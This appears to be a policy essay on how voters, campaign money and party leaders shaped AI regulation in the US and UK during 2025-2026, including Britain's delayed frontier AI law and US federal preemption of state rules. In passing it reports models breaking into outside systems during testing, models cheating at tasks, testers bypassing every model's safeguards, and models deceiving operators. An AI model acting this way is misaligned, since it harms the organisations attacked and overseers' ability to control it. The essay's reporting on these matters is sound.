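Even in California, dependence on the technology industry's tax revenue does not fully determine politicians' positions on AI. Governor Gavin Newsom had long been close to the industry and reluctant to regulate AI, but in November 2026 he published a lengthy report calling for strict oversight, although the state needed the revenue as much as ever. Newsom is likely to run for president in 2028, and his change of position suggests that ambitious politicians now expect support for regulation to win votes.

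### Whether voters want growth first

Large majorities of Americans choose safety over speed when pollsters ask them to pick between the two. In the spring of 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Four in five chose to keep the rules, including 79 per cent of Republicans.

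*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most registered voters preferred stricter rules even when the question raised the possibility that China would get ahead, which is the usual argument against regulation. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports a similar result from September 2026: 86 per cent of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted to pause work on powerful AI to assess its safety and 47 per cent wanted to slow it for the same reason, while 14 per cent preferred the current pace and 5 per cent a faster one.

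Campaigners commission some of these polls, but their results are broadly in line with those of the others. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that likely voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21.

| Poll | Date and sample | Choice or proposal | Result |
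|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 25 April to 5 May 2025, US adults | Keep safety rules though AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible | 80% to 9% |
| Change Research, reported by Swartz | 3 to 7 April 2026, 2,702 US registered voters | Stricter rules, though China might take the lead | Majority in favour |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 US likely voters | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
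| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24 to 27 September 2026, 1,202 US adults | Put safety before staying ahead in innovation | 81% in favour |
| YouGov for Control AI | January 2025, more than 2,000 British adults | Make developers prove that systems are safe before release | 87% in favour |

Control AI, which commissioned the British poll, campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research bodies, published a more neutral survey of 3,513 UK residents in March 2025. In it, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent about two years earlier. Neither British question required a choice between safety and growth, so the evidence about that choice is stronger for the United States.

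Respondents also want conflicting things. In a mid-September YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. In late September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults to rate the importance of several aims separately. About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Most said the same of economic growth, about half of innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

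The questions in the table also present only a mild trade-off. Slower AI is hardly a sacrifice for people who already think it is developing too fast, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of adults, including 54 per cent of Republicans, hold that view. The questions don't mention a smaller pension or a lost job at a data centre, so the answers show that few voters want AI companies to have priority over safety, but not how much income voters would give up for safety.

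### Popular rules that decide few votes

A politician can ignore a popular policy if people vote on other things. In a New York Times/Siena poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, less than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote in the 2026 midterm elections. The subject ranked joint 19th, while 22 per cent named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 per cent chose AI as the country's most important problem. In Britain, immigration, the economy and health led lists of the most important issues throughout 2025, and AI ranked far below them.

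A much larger figure circulated after the midterms. Walters writes that 56 per cent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor. The number comes from an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). The 56 per cent therefore refers only to data centres, and voters could name several factors.

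People oppose data centres mostly for reasons other than catastrophic risk. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey in which 65 per cent of 1,000 American adults opposed building data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28 per cent of respondents cited the environment, 15 per cent noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

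Where the costs were this visible, voters approved 40 of 41 measures restricting data centres, by the same article's count, though other counts differ. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only required approval or changed zoning. Still, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Voters worried about water and electricity may therefore slow AI development more than any safety law has.

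Politicians responded to the same pressure. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said that the state would be the centre of AI development. As opposition grew, he announced a halt to data centre permits, but he still lost the election. No governor had a similar reason to change position on testing frontier models.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

When most voters are paying little attention, a small group that cares intensely can have more influence. US law allows campaign groups called super PACs to raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in 2026, and both got much of their money from the AI industry.

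Leading the Future, a super PAC network, wants a light national framework for AI in place of separate state laws. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), it raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The network copied the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily in 2024 to punish politicians who favoured stricter rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the network's advertisements promoted candidates on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, often without mentioning AI. This suggests that the industry did not believe voters put AI growth first.

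Public First was founded as a counterweight and supports stricter oversight. Its non-profit arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network.

Their largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had written New York's law on frontier AI, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost. Because the side that spent less won, the result is weak evidence that industry money decided the race, but it showed other legislators that they might face millions of dollars in opposition spending if they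 wrote such a law.

Both networks then largely withdrew from competitive races. Sledge found in federal election records that they had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. Leading the Future's allies made one large exception late in the campaign, spending $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

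| Network | Spending in the midterms | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54m | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | More than $63m | 10 of 17 |

The table uses NDTV Profit's totals, and Public First's spending is the figure the group itself gave. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli account that draws on Politico, gives totals of $44.4 million for supporters of regulation and $27.9 million for the industry's side. The side that wanted more regulation spent more in both counts. The success rates mean little, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its spending also did not always secure a candidate's loyalty. Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, came out in favour of state AI rules after the group had spent over $2 million on advertisements for him.

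Industry money is more effective at blocking laws than at winning elections. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so opponents can stop it by preventing either one. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) nevertheless argues that the Democrats' victory made a strong law on frontier AI much more likely, partly because members of Congress will be less afraid of the industry's money. If the party holds 56 Senate seats, it will need four Republican votes to reach 60. *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (National Law Review, 2026) is more cautious, because Democrats disagree about what to pass and the administration has opposed binding safety requirements.

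### Influence in London

Spending limits leave less room for this kind of money in British elections. In 2024 a party contesting every seat in Great Britain could spend about £34 million on its national campaign. Leading the Future alone raised almost three times as much. Companies that want to influence British policy therefore rely more on access to ministers and officials. Spotlight on Corruption found that ministers' meetings about data centres were mostly with businesses. Frequent meetings do not prove that the companies changed a decision.

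The copyright dispute shows that organised opposition can limit what technology companies gain from their access to ministers. In December 2024 ministers proposed letting developers train AI on protected works unless the owners objected, which technology companies had wanted. Musicians, authors and publishers campaigned against the plan, the House of Lords repeatedly voted for amendments to protect them, and ministers stopped describing it as their preferred option. The creative industries are rich, famous and well organised, and the proposal directly threatened their income. Everyone would benefit from preventing an AI catastrophe, but few people have a comparable reason to spend time lobbying. Control AI has tried to make up for this lack of lobbying, and by December 2025 it had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support binding rules on the most powerful systems.

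### How an industry can ask for limits and oppose them

Much of the pressure to slow down has come from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with the support of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, but Trump refused, citing China.

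Some of the apparent contradiction arises because different people took different positions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to the campaign against strict rules, while its chief executive endorsed a slowdown. Many OpenAI employees objected to that campaign after Bores's defeat, and Brockman then dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future. Anthropic and OpenAI are also commercial rivals, so a rule acceptable to both might still help one more than the other.

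A company can also race today and ask for common limits without contradiction, because those limits would slow its rivals too. Critics think this excuses the companies too readily. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Hashim and colleagues quote, complained that Amodei should lead by example instead of waiting for others. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while preparing the largest stock market listing in history, which would speed up the technology it was warning about.

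The kind of limit a company will accept also matters. Leading the Future says it wants regulation too, but a weak national law that replaced stronger state laws could leave developers with fewer duties. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* reports that companies spent 2023 insisting that they were "pro-regulation", before resistance to rules on the industry hardened.

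Money and concessions are better evidence of priorities than statements. Supporting the September call required little of Musk, who also spent more than $445 million on the election, including about $224 million for Republicans in Texas, whose party leader had rejected a slowdown. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First's non-profit arm was a real expense for a company making losses, though a reputation for caution may help it win customers. The employees who signed the letter had less to gain, since a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares.

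### Voters, lobbies or party leaders

Voters' short-sightedness explains why politicians get so little credit for prevention, but not why a government would resist rules that four-fifths of the public support. A president who simply followed public opinion would accept independent testing, because it is popular and few people would vote against it. Trump instead announced an agreement on self-regulation with AI companies the day before Quinnipiac published its September poll. According to Labow, only 31 per cent of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, but just 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the subject and 39 per cent trusted neither party. Trump could take an unpopular position at little electoral risk because so few people trusted the opposition on AI or based their vote on frontier safety.

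Organised interests explain more of what happens in Congress, where one well-funded opponent can hold up a bill. They are less convincing as a general explanation, because both sides had money in 2026 and Britain also has no frontier AI law, despite much tighter limits on campaign spending.

Party leaders' own choices best explain the record. Trump's opposition to slowing down conflicts with the views of many Republican voters and, since September, with the stated wishes of the largest laboratories, so neither group can have dictated it. In Britain, Starmer's government chose its growth target before any minister had to weigh it against a particular AI rule. Leaders have this freedom because frontier safety decides few votes, but could lose it quickly. Voters could see the costs of data centres, and the governor of Texas changed his position on them within about a year.

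## Britain's delayed AI law and its dependence on the United States

Britain's governing party, Labour, promised a law on frontier AI before it took office, which makes its inaction easier to judge. Its 2024 manifesto, quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, committed ministers only to "seek to establish" a suitable law, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026).

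The government then missed one deadline after another. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the law would come within a year, as Jackson (2025) reports in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. A draft was due by the end of 2024, but none appeared. In March 2025 the technology department promised a public consultation, but a year later it had not held one. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill, according to a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026). Another law firm, writing on Mondaq, expects the next King's Speech in late 2027 at the earliest. Ministers can introduce a bill at any time, but in early December 2026 they had no timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

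### What compulsory testing would have changed

According to Jackson, the bill was mainly intended to make an existing promise legally binding. In November 2023, nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had agreed to let governments test their most capable models before release.

Under the voluntary arrangement, companies decide which models to hand over and when. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the new institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. Access has improved greatly since then. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs in July 2026 that AISI had evaluated all the main recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

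At the same hearing, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard objected that the tests were incomplete. AISI could not verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it had only interim results for two Anthropic models because the testing period was short. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail.

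Voluntary testing is also least reliable for the models that most need it. A company loses little by submitting a model that it expects to do well, but it has a reason to hold back one that might embarrass it or that it is in a hurry to sell. A legal duty to submit models would remove this choice for any company that wanted British customers. It would not necessarily let ministers stop a dangerous model, because the law could require testing without requiring the model to pass. The government never published a draft of the bill, so it is unclear whether it would have included a power to block releases.

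### A bill for growth

The May 2026 King's Speech included a Regulating for Growth Bill. According to City AM's *Ministers to be handed ‘statutory powers’ to steer regulator’s growth agenda*, the bill would give regulators such as the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive a legal mandate to prioritise growth "without undermining their important core function". It would also let ministers steer these regulators by defining what growth means in each field.

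The bill would also create powers for regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator relaxes or adapts some rules so that a company can try out a product under supervision. The Department for Business & Trade's *UK to become world's fastest market to commercialise innovation with regulatory shake-up* gives the example of crewless ships, because much of maritime law was written before they existed.

The AI Growth Lab is a planned sandbox for AI products in many industries. In February 2026 the minister, Narayan, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), that the lab's design was unfinished and that it might have to leave the rules on human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property unchanged. So far the government has launched only an advisory version, described in the Ministry of Justice's *Advisory AI Growth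 Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*. This version helps legal technology firms understand the existing rules, but does not change the law or approve their products.

None of this deals directly with catastrophic risk. A sandbox helps companies put AI into law firms, hospitals or ships, whereas the promised AI bill was about the few companies that build frontier models. The growth bill gives those few companies no new safety duties. It could still affect catastrophic risk indirectly. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, oversees British laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, so pressure on it to favour growth could weaken a safeguard against biological weapons. The promise to protect core functions should prevent this if ministers keep it.

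Hansen, writing in the left-wing magazine *Chartist*, argues that the government abandoned its manifesto pledge in favour of the growth bill. But the AI bill and the growth bill do not conflict, and Parliament could have passed both. The growth bill shows instead that ministers had parliamentary time for a major bill on regulation and chose to use it for growth.

### Why ministers kept putting it off

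Ministers may have feared offending Donald Trump, but the direct evidence for this comes from anonymous sources. In February 2025, according to Jackson, unnamed Labour figures told the Guardian that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer because they hoped to please the new administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, said on the record that the committee had asked the science minister whether American criticism lay behind the delay, but she did not claim to know the answer. A year later Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, suspected that a "Washington effect" was to blame for the missing law.

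The timing fits fairly well with American influence on the delay. Kyle made his promise two months before Trump took office. In February 2025 the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, attacked "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris, where Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration. Reports that the bill would be delayed appeared the same month. However, the government had already missed its date for a draft before Trump's inauguration. When Washington later suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal, the known American complaints were about tax, food standards and online content, not testing frontier models.

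The hope of attracting investment is better documented, because ministers and officials stated it themselves. In March 2025 the technology department said it was refining its proposals so they would "incentivise innovation and investment". Blair McDougall, a business minister, told MPs in July 2026 that his own approach to regulation aimed to bring in investment, though he left AI regulation to Narayan.

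A testing law would put little of the expected growth at risk. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs use OECD estimates to calculate that AI could add up to £38 billion to British output each year, making the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. If a testing duty made every frontier model reach Britain a month late, the country would always be a month behind on that path, and its annual output would be about £3 billion lower, or 0.1 per cent of GDP. This estimate is pessimistic because it uses the top of the OECD's range and AISI already does much of its testing before models are released.

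TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that by September 2026 OpenAI, one of the companies ministers were courting, had called for mandatory safety requirements on frontier developers, including independent assessments. OpenAI's support may be self-interested, but it made it harder for ministers to argue that a testing law would drive the company away.

The copyright dispute gave ministers another reason to avoid an AI bill. In 2025 peers used a data bill to fight for the rights of artists and writers, and they could have amended an AI bill in the same way. The dispute was still unsettled in March 2026, when a Lords committee blamed widespread unlicensed use of creative work and rejected the idea that copyright law was out of date, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026). The dispute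 might explain why ministers delayed a broad AI bill, but it is a weaker reason for delaying a short bill on testing, which would not have had to settle who pays for training data.

At Labour's conference in September 2026, Narayan argued against any new law, saying that copyright already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who considered this an overstatement. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed work risks being sued by the owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Narayan's argument also overlooks the purpose of the promised bill. American companies train their models abroad and sell them in Britain, and copyright law does not require anyone to check whether those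 models could help to make a biological weapon.

Lack of parliamentary time explains very little of the delay. The article in LabourList attributes it to "competing priorities", yet the 2026 legislative programme included a levy on overnight visitors and a bill on sporting events. Ministers also acted quickly when the harm from AI was already visible. When they found that the Online Safety Act did not cover some chatbots, they sought powers in a policing bill to close the gap. A government that gives little weight to future losses would behave this way.

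A more serious reason to wait is that an early law could be a bad one. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that "static forms of regulation" might not suit where the technology was going. He also said he saw no need to reform AISI to improve its access. In August he told Reuters that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

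That is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty if ministers act when the system fails. By the autumn it had partly failed because, according to Mondaq, Anthropic did not submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The government responded with money and diplomacy but did not promise a law.

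### What Britain needs from the United States

In 2024 a Lords committee warned that Britain could become strategically dependent on foreign technology firms, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The committee thought the government had focused too narrowly on AI safety and wanted it to put more effort into commercial opportunities and near-term risks. Two years later, Narayan described this dependence in evidence to the Business and Trade Committee. He said that a country cannot run AI systems without chips from the American company Nvidia, and that Britain could not make its own equivalent even over several years. One of his first acts as minister was to negotiate for 100,000 advanced chips. His longer-term plan was to find other suppliers and then build British products in a few fields, such as chips for running finished models.

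Britain also needs American models and reasonable terms of trade. Washington has held up a technology agreement over unrelated disputes, so ministers have reason to fear it would respond to a frontier AI law in the same way. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, said at the July hearing that the United States had recently delayed British access to some advanced models.

A British testing law would depend on the threat to keep untested models off the British market. If a company refused testing and Britain enforced the ban, the company would lose its sales in one medium-sized country, while British firms, hospitals and security agencies would lose a tool that their foreign counterparts had. As models improve, such a ban would hurt Britain more, which would make the threat less believable. The European Union, with an economy about five times as large, can make the same threat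 more convincingly.

Britain still has some leverage. AISI has expertise that the companies find useful, and much of Google DeepMind's staff works in London. A company that had already given AISI early access would also find it awkward to leave the British market over a law requiring that access.

### Whether access brings influence or silence

Narayan argues that the voluntary system works. He told MPs in July that Britain was the only country outside the United States that could test the leading American companies' closed models before release, and that it had won this access through "capability, not statute". AISI uses the results to help the companies fix weaknesses and passes on what it learns to the intelligence agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre. Narayan did not rule out a legal footing for AISI, but he called the access "very tenuous" and wanted any change judged by whether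 it would preserve that access.

This brings some influence, but when AISI advises a company to delay or repair a model, the company can ignore the advice. When Maynard suggested that Britain could not stop a model from being released, Narayan agreed and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either. In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

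The evidence mostly suggests that AISI's scientists speak openly, though a critic could say that Britain keeps its access by staying silent. In December 2025 the institute reported that its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they examined, as Onwurah reminded Narayan. It has also published research on models that cheat at their tasks, and in November 2026 it warned the prime minister about the pace of development in a letter that the government made public. Outsiders cannot tell what the institute leaves out of its reports, but its publications show that it is willing to offend companies.

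The government has not been silent towards Washington. Andy Burnham called for international safeguards on 30 November 2026, although Trump had declared in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as WSOC-TV reports. Fear of losing access seems to have affected legislation more than speeches, which carry much less risk, since Narayan treated that access as a reason to be wary of changing the system. He did not say that any company had threatened to withdraw if Parliament acted.

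If ministers held back from legislating partly to protect AISI's access, the policy has had mixed results. AISI tested many important models between 2024 and 2026. Yet after two years without a UK law, Washington was still able to delay British access, and Anthropic to withhold a model.

### Parliament's demands in 2026

Pressure for legislation grew after the summer's incidents. Members of both Houses put forward four main proposals, which differ a good deal in what they would do about frontier AI.

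| Proposal | Main powers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September | A single AI regulator, with heavier duties for riskier systems | Government made no commitment |
| Alex Sobel's bill, September | A ban on superintelligence and controls on its precursors | No government support |
| Amendments in the House of Lords | Emergency shutdown of data centres or AI systems | Government opposed them |
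| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November | A regulator able to pause training and prohibit deployment | No bill promised |

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress. It found that the government had focused on growth but had also taken important steps against some risks, especially to national security. The proposed regulator would still matter for frontier AI because it could test systems before they went on sale and withdraw dangerous ones, as Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) explain in *AI & Human Rights*. They also warn that one body covering every industry might lack specialist knowledge.

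The government's reply was due on 14 November, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), and came six days late. Ministers did not commit to an AI bill, a new regulator or a legal footing for AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs that committee, introduced a separate bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill would ban any AI system able to seriously damage British security by overpowering or evading the human authorities. Since this definition depends on what a system can do, officials might be unable to apply it until the system was already dangerous. The bill would therefore also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could be used to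 build such a system. Few companies could attempt superintelligence in Britain, so the bill would probably have more effect on diplomacy, since it would commit the country to seeking an international ban. More than 70 MPs and peers supported a prohibition. The bill's second reading was scheduled for 13 November, but backbench bills seldom become law without the government's help.

Peers proposed the emergency power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let a minister, as a last resort, order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system that threatened essential services or human life. The Cabinet Office replied that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop others from developing or misusing systems abroad. That is true of a model running in California, but the objection is weaker for a system running in a British data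 centre, where a domestic power could be used. The government's stated reason was that the power would not work, so the refusal is not clear evidence that it put investment first.

The business committee's plan comes closest to the 2024 manifesto and in some ways goes beyond it. MPs heard that companies set different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. They want a bill in the next session to create a regulator, separate from AISI, with powers over training and testing as well as release. These powers would fill a gap in the original promise, because the models that attacked outside systems in 2026 did so while their makers were still testing them, and a check shortly before release might have come too late.

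Burnham moved towards these demands in what he said, but did not legislate for them. He told senior MPs on 30 November that developers should have to disclose what they know about the risks, report incidents rapidly and accept independent checks, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the milder official account, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help.

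Burnham has not promised a bill because he thinks countries should first agree on common principles, which he hopes they will do in a Manchester Compact at the G20 summit in November 2027. Waiting for agreement makes sense for limits on development, which companies could escape by moving, but less sense for incident reports and safety tests. If ministers wait for both the summit and the next King's Speech, a law is unlikely to take effect before 2028, about four years after Labour promised it. According to Business Quarter, Burnham accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the summit.

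## American federal deregulation and the states' response

The United States had a few binding federal rules for frontier developers, of the kind Britain has promised but not passed, and then revoked them. President Biden introduced the rules by executive order in October 2023. A president can use an executive order to instruct federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way.

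### What Biden's order required

The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health. The definition in the Federal Register (2023) includes models that could help non-experts make biological weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Loss of control was therefore a concern of federal policy from the start. Companies that were developing such a model, or intended to, had to give the government:

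- information about current and planned training, and how they protected it from attackers
- details of who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and how the company kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and the company's response to them.

Until the Commerce Department chose other thresholds, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report where the clusters were, so officials would have known about the machines before a model existed. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days.

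Biden's reporting duties required companies to hand over their test results but not to pass the tests, and gave officials no power to delay a release. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when he left office.

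Trump cancelled the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he signed a replacement that aimed to remove barriers to American leadership in AI and put no reporting duties on developers. Federal testing then depended on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not make test results public or include every frontier company.

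Trump later gave an economic reason for the change, accusing Biden of trying to "paralyze this industry". But reports of this kind cost a large developer very little, and cancelling them can hardly have helped growth. Doubt about the danger, or hostility to a predecessor's rules, explains the decision at least as well as a choice of growth over safety does.

### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published a 28-page AI Action Plan. The Washington Times (2025) lists its three parts as faster innovation, AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. David Sacks and two other White House advisers had been promoting Silicon Valley's belief in speed and scale, according to Fortune (2025), and the plan's growth measures reflect that belief. Agencies were to find and repeal federal rules that held AI back, speed up permits for data centres, and promote exports of American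 chips and models. They were also to steer AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws.

The plan did deal with dangerous capabilities. CAISI was to test frontier models to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Institutions that received federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders and customers. The plan also recommended research on how models reach their answers and how people can keep control of them.

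None of this required a frontier developer to do anything before releasing a model, because the DNA rule would bind universities and laboratories and the testing was voluntary. The administration was willing to study the danger on a small budget, but it avoided every measure that might have slowed a company down.

The White House moved partway back towards early oversight in June 2026. Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, had "upended" its thinking, according to CIO Dive. Under a new order, companies can let the government examine a powerful model for 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline allowed 90 days and that the final text rules out any licence or compulsory clearance.

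This goes further than Biden's order in one respect, because officials can examine the model itself and not just the company's account of it. However, companies can refuse the examination, and agencies decide which models qualify based on the models' cyber capabilities, so one that was mediocre at hacking but good at deceiving its operators might be left out. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from safety, such as whether a model is aligned with human values, to security against outside threats.

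### Attempts to stop the states

With few federal rules left, states began writing their own. The administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop them through preemption, which is federal action that overrides or blocks state law.

| Date | Attempt | Legal means | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Clause in a budget bill | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
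| Late 2025 | Ban on state AI rules | Amendment to the annual defence bill | Failed |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits, funding conditions, agency rulings | No court ruling on its theory yet |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Recommendations to Congress | Not law |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Three-year freeze in a draft bill | Sponsors split it into smaller bills |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Federal duties that displace similar state ones | Under revision |

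Senator Ted Cruz led the campaign for the moratorium, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). Because the moratorium was part of a budget bill, it needed only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes, but 99 senators voted against it. The vote is weak evidence that they wanted rules for frontier AI, because the moratorium would also have stopped popular state laws on children's safety and faked images.

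Trump tried again in November 2025, asking Republicans to put a ban on state AI regulation in the defence bill or pass it separately. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) quotes his openly economic argument that state rules threatened a "Major Growth 'Engine'" and that AI investment was making the American economy the hottest in the world. When that failed too, Trump turned to an executive order.

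A president cannot repeal a state law, so *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House order of 11 December, works through federal agencies. It sets up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they interfere with trade between states. The commerce secretary was to list "onerous" laws within 90 days, and states on the list would lose access to certain federal broadband money. Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws. Two regulators were to look for grounds on which existing federal powers might override state rules.

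Trump gave the race with America's adversaries as the reason. He also promised in the order that the national law he wants will leave room for state rules on child safety, data centres and government use of AI. The order makes no such exemption for rules against catastrophic risk and never mentions that risk.

The lawsuits and threats had mixed effects. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems. The state replaced the law with a milder version in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That was a victory for the administration, but the law had little to do with catastrophic risks from AI.

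A Utah bill dealt much more directly with AI safety. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed requiring developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and allowing whistleblowers to sue. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a committee without dissent but then died in the senate. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, and plans to reintroduce the bill.

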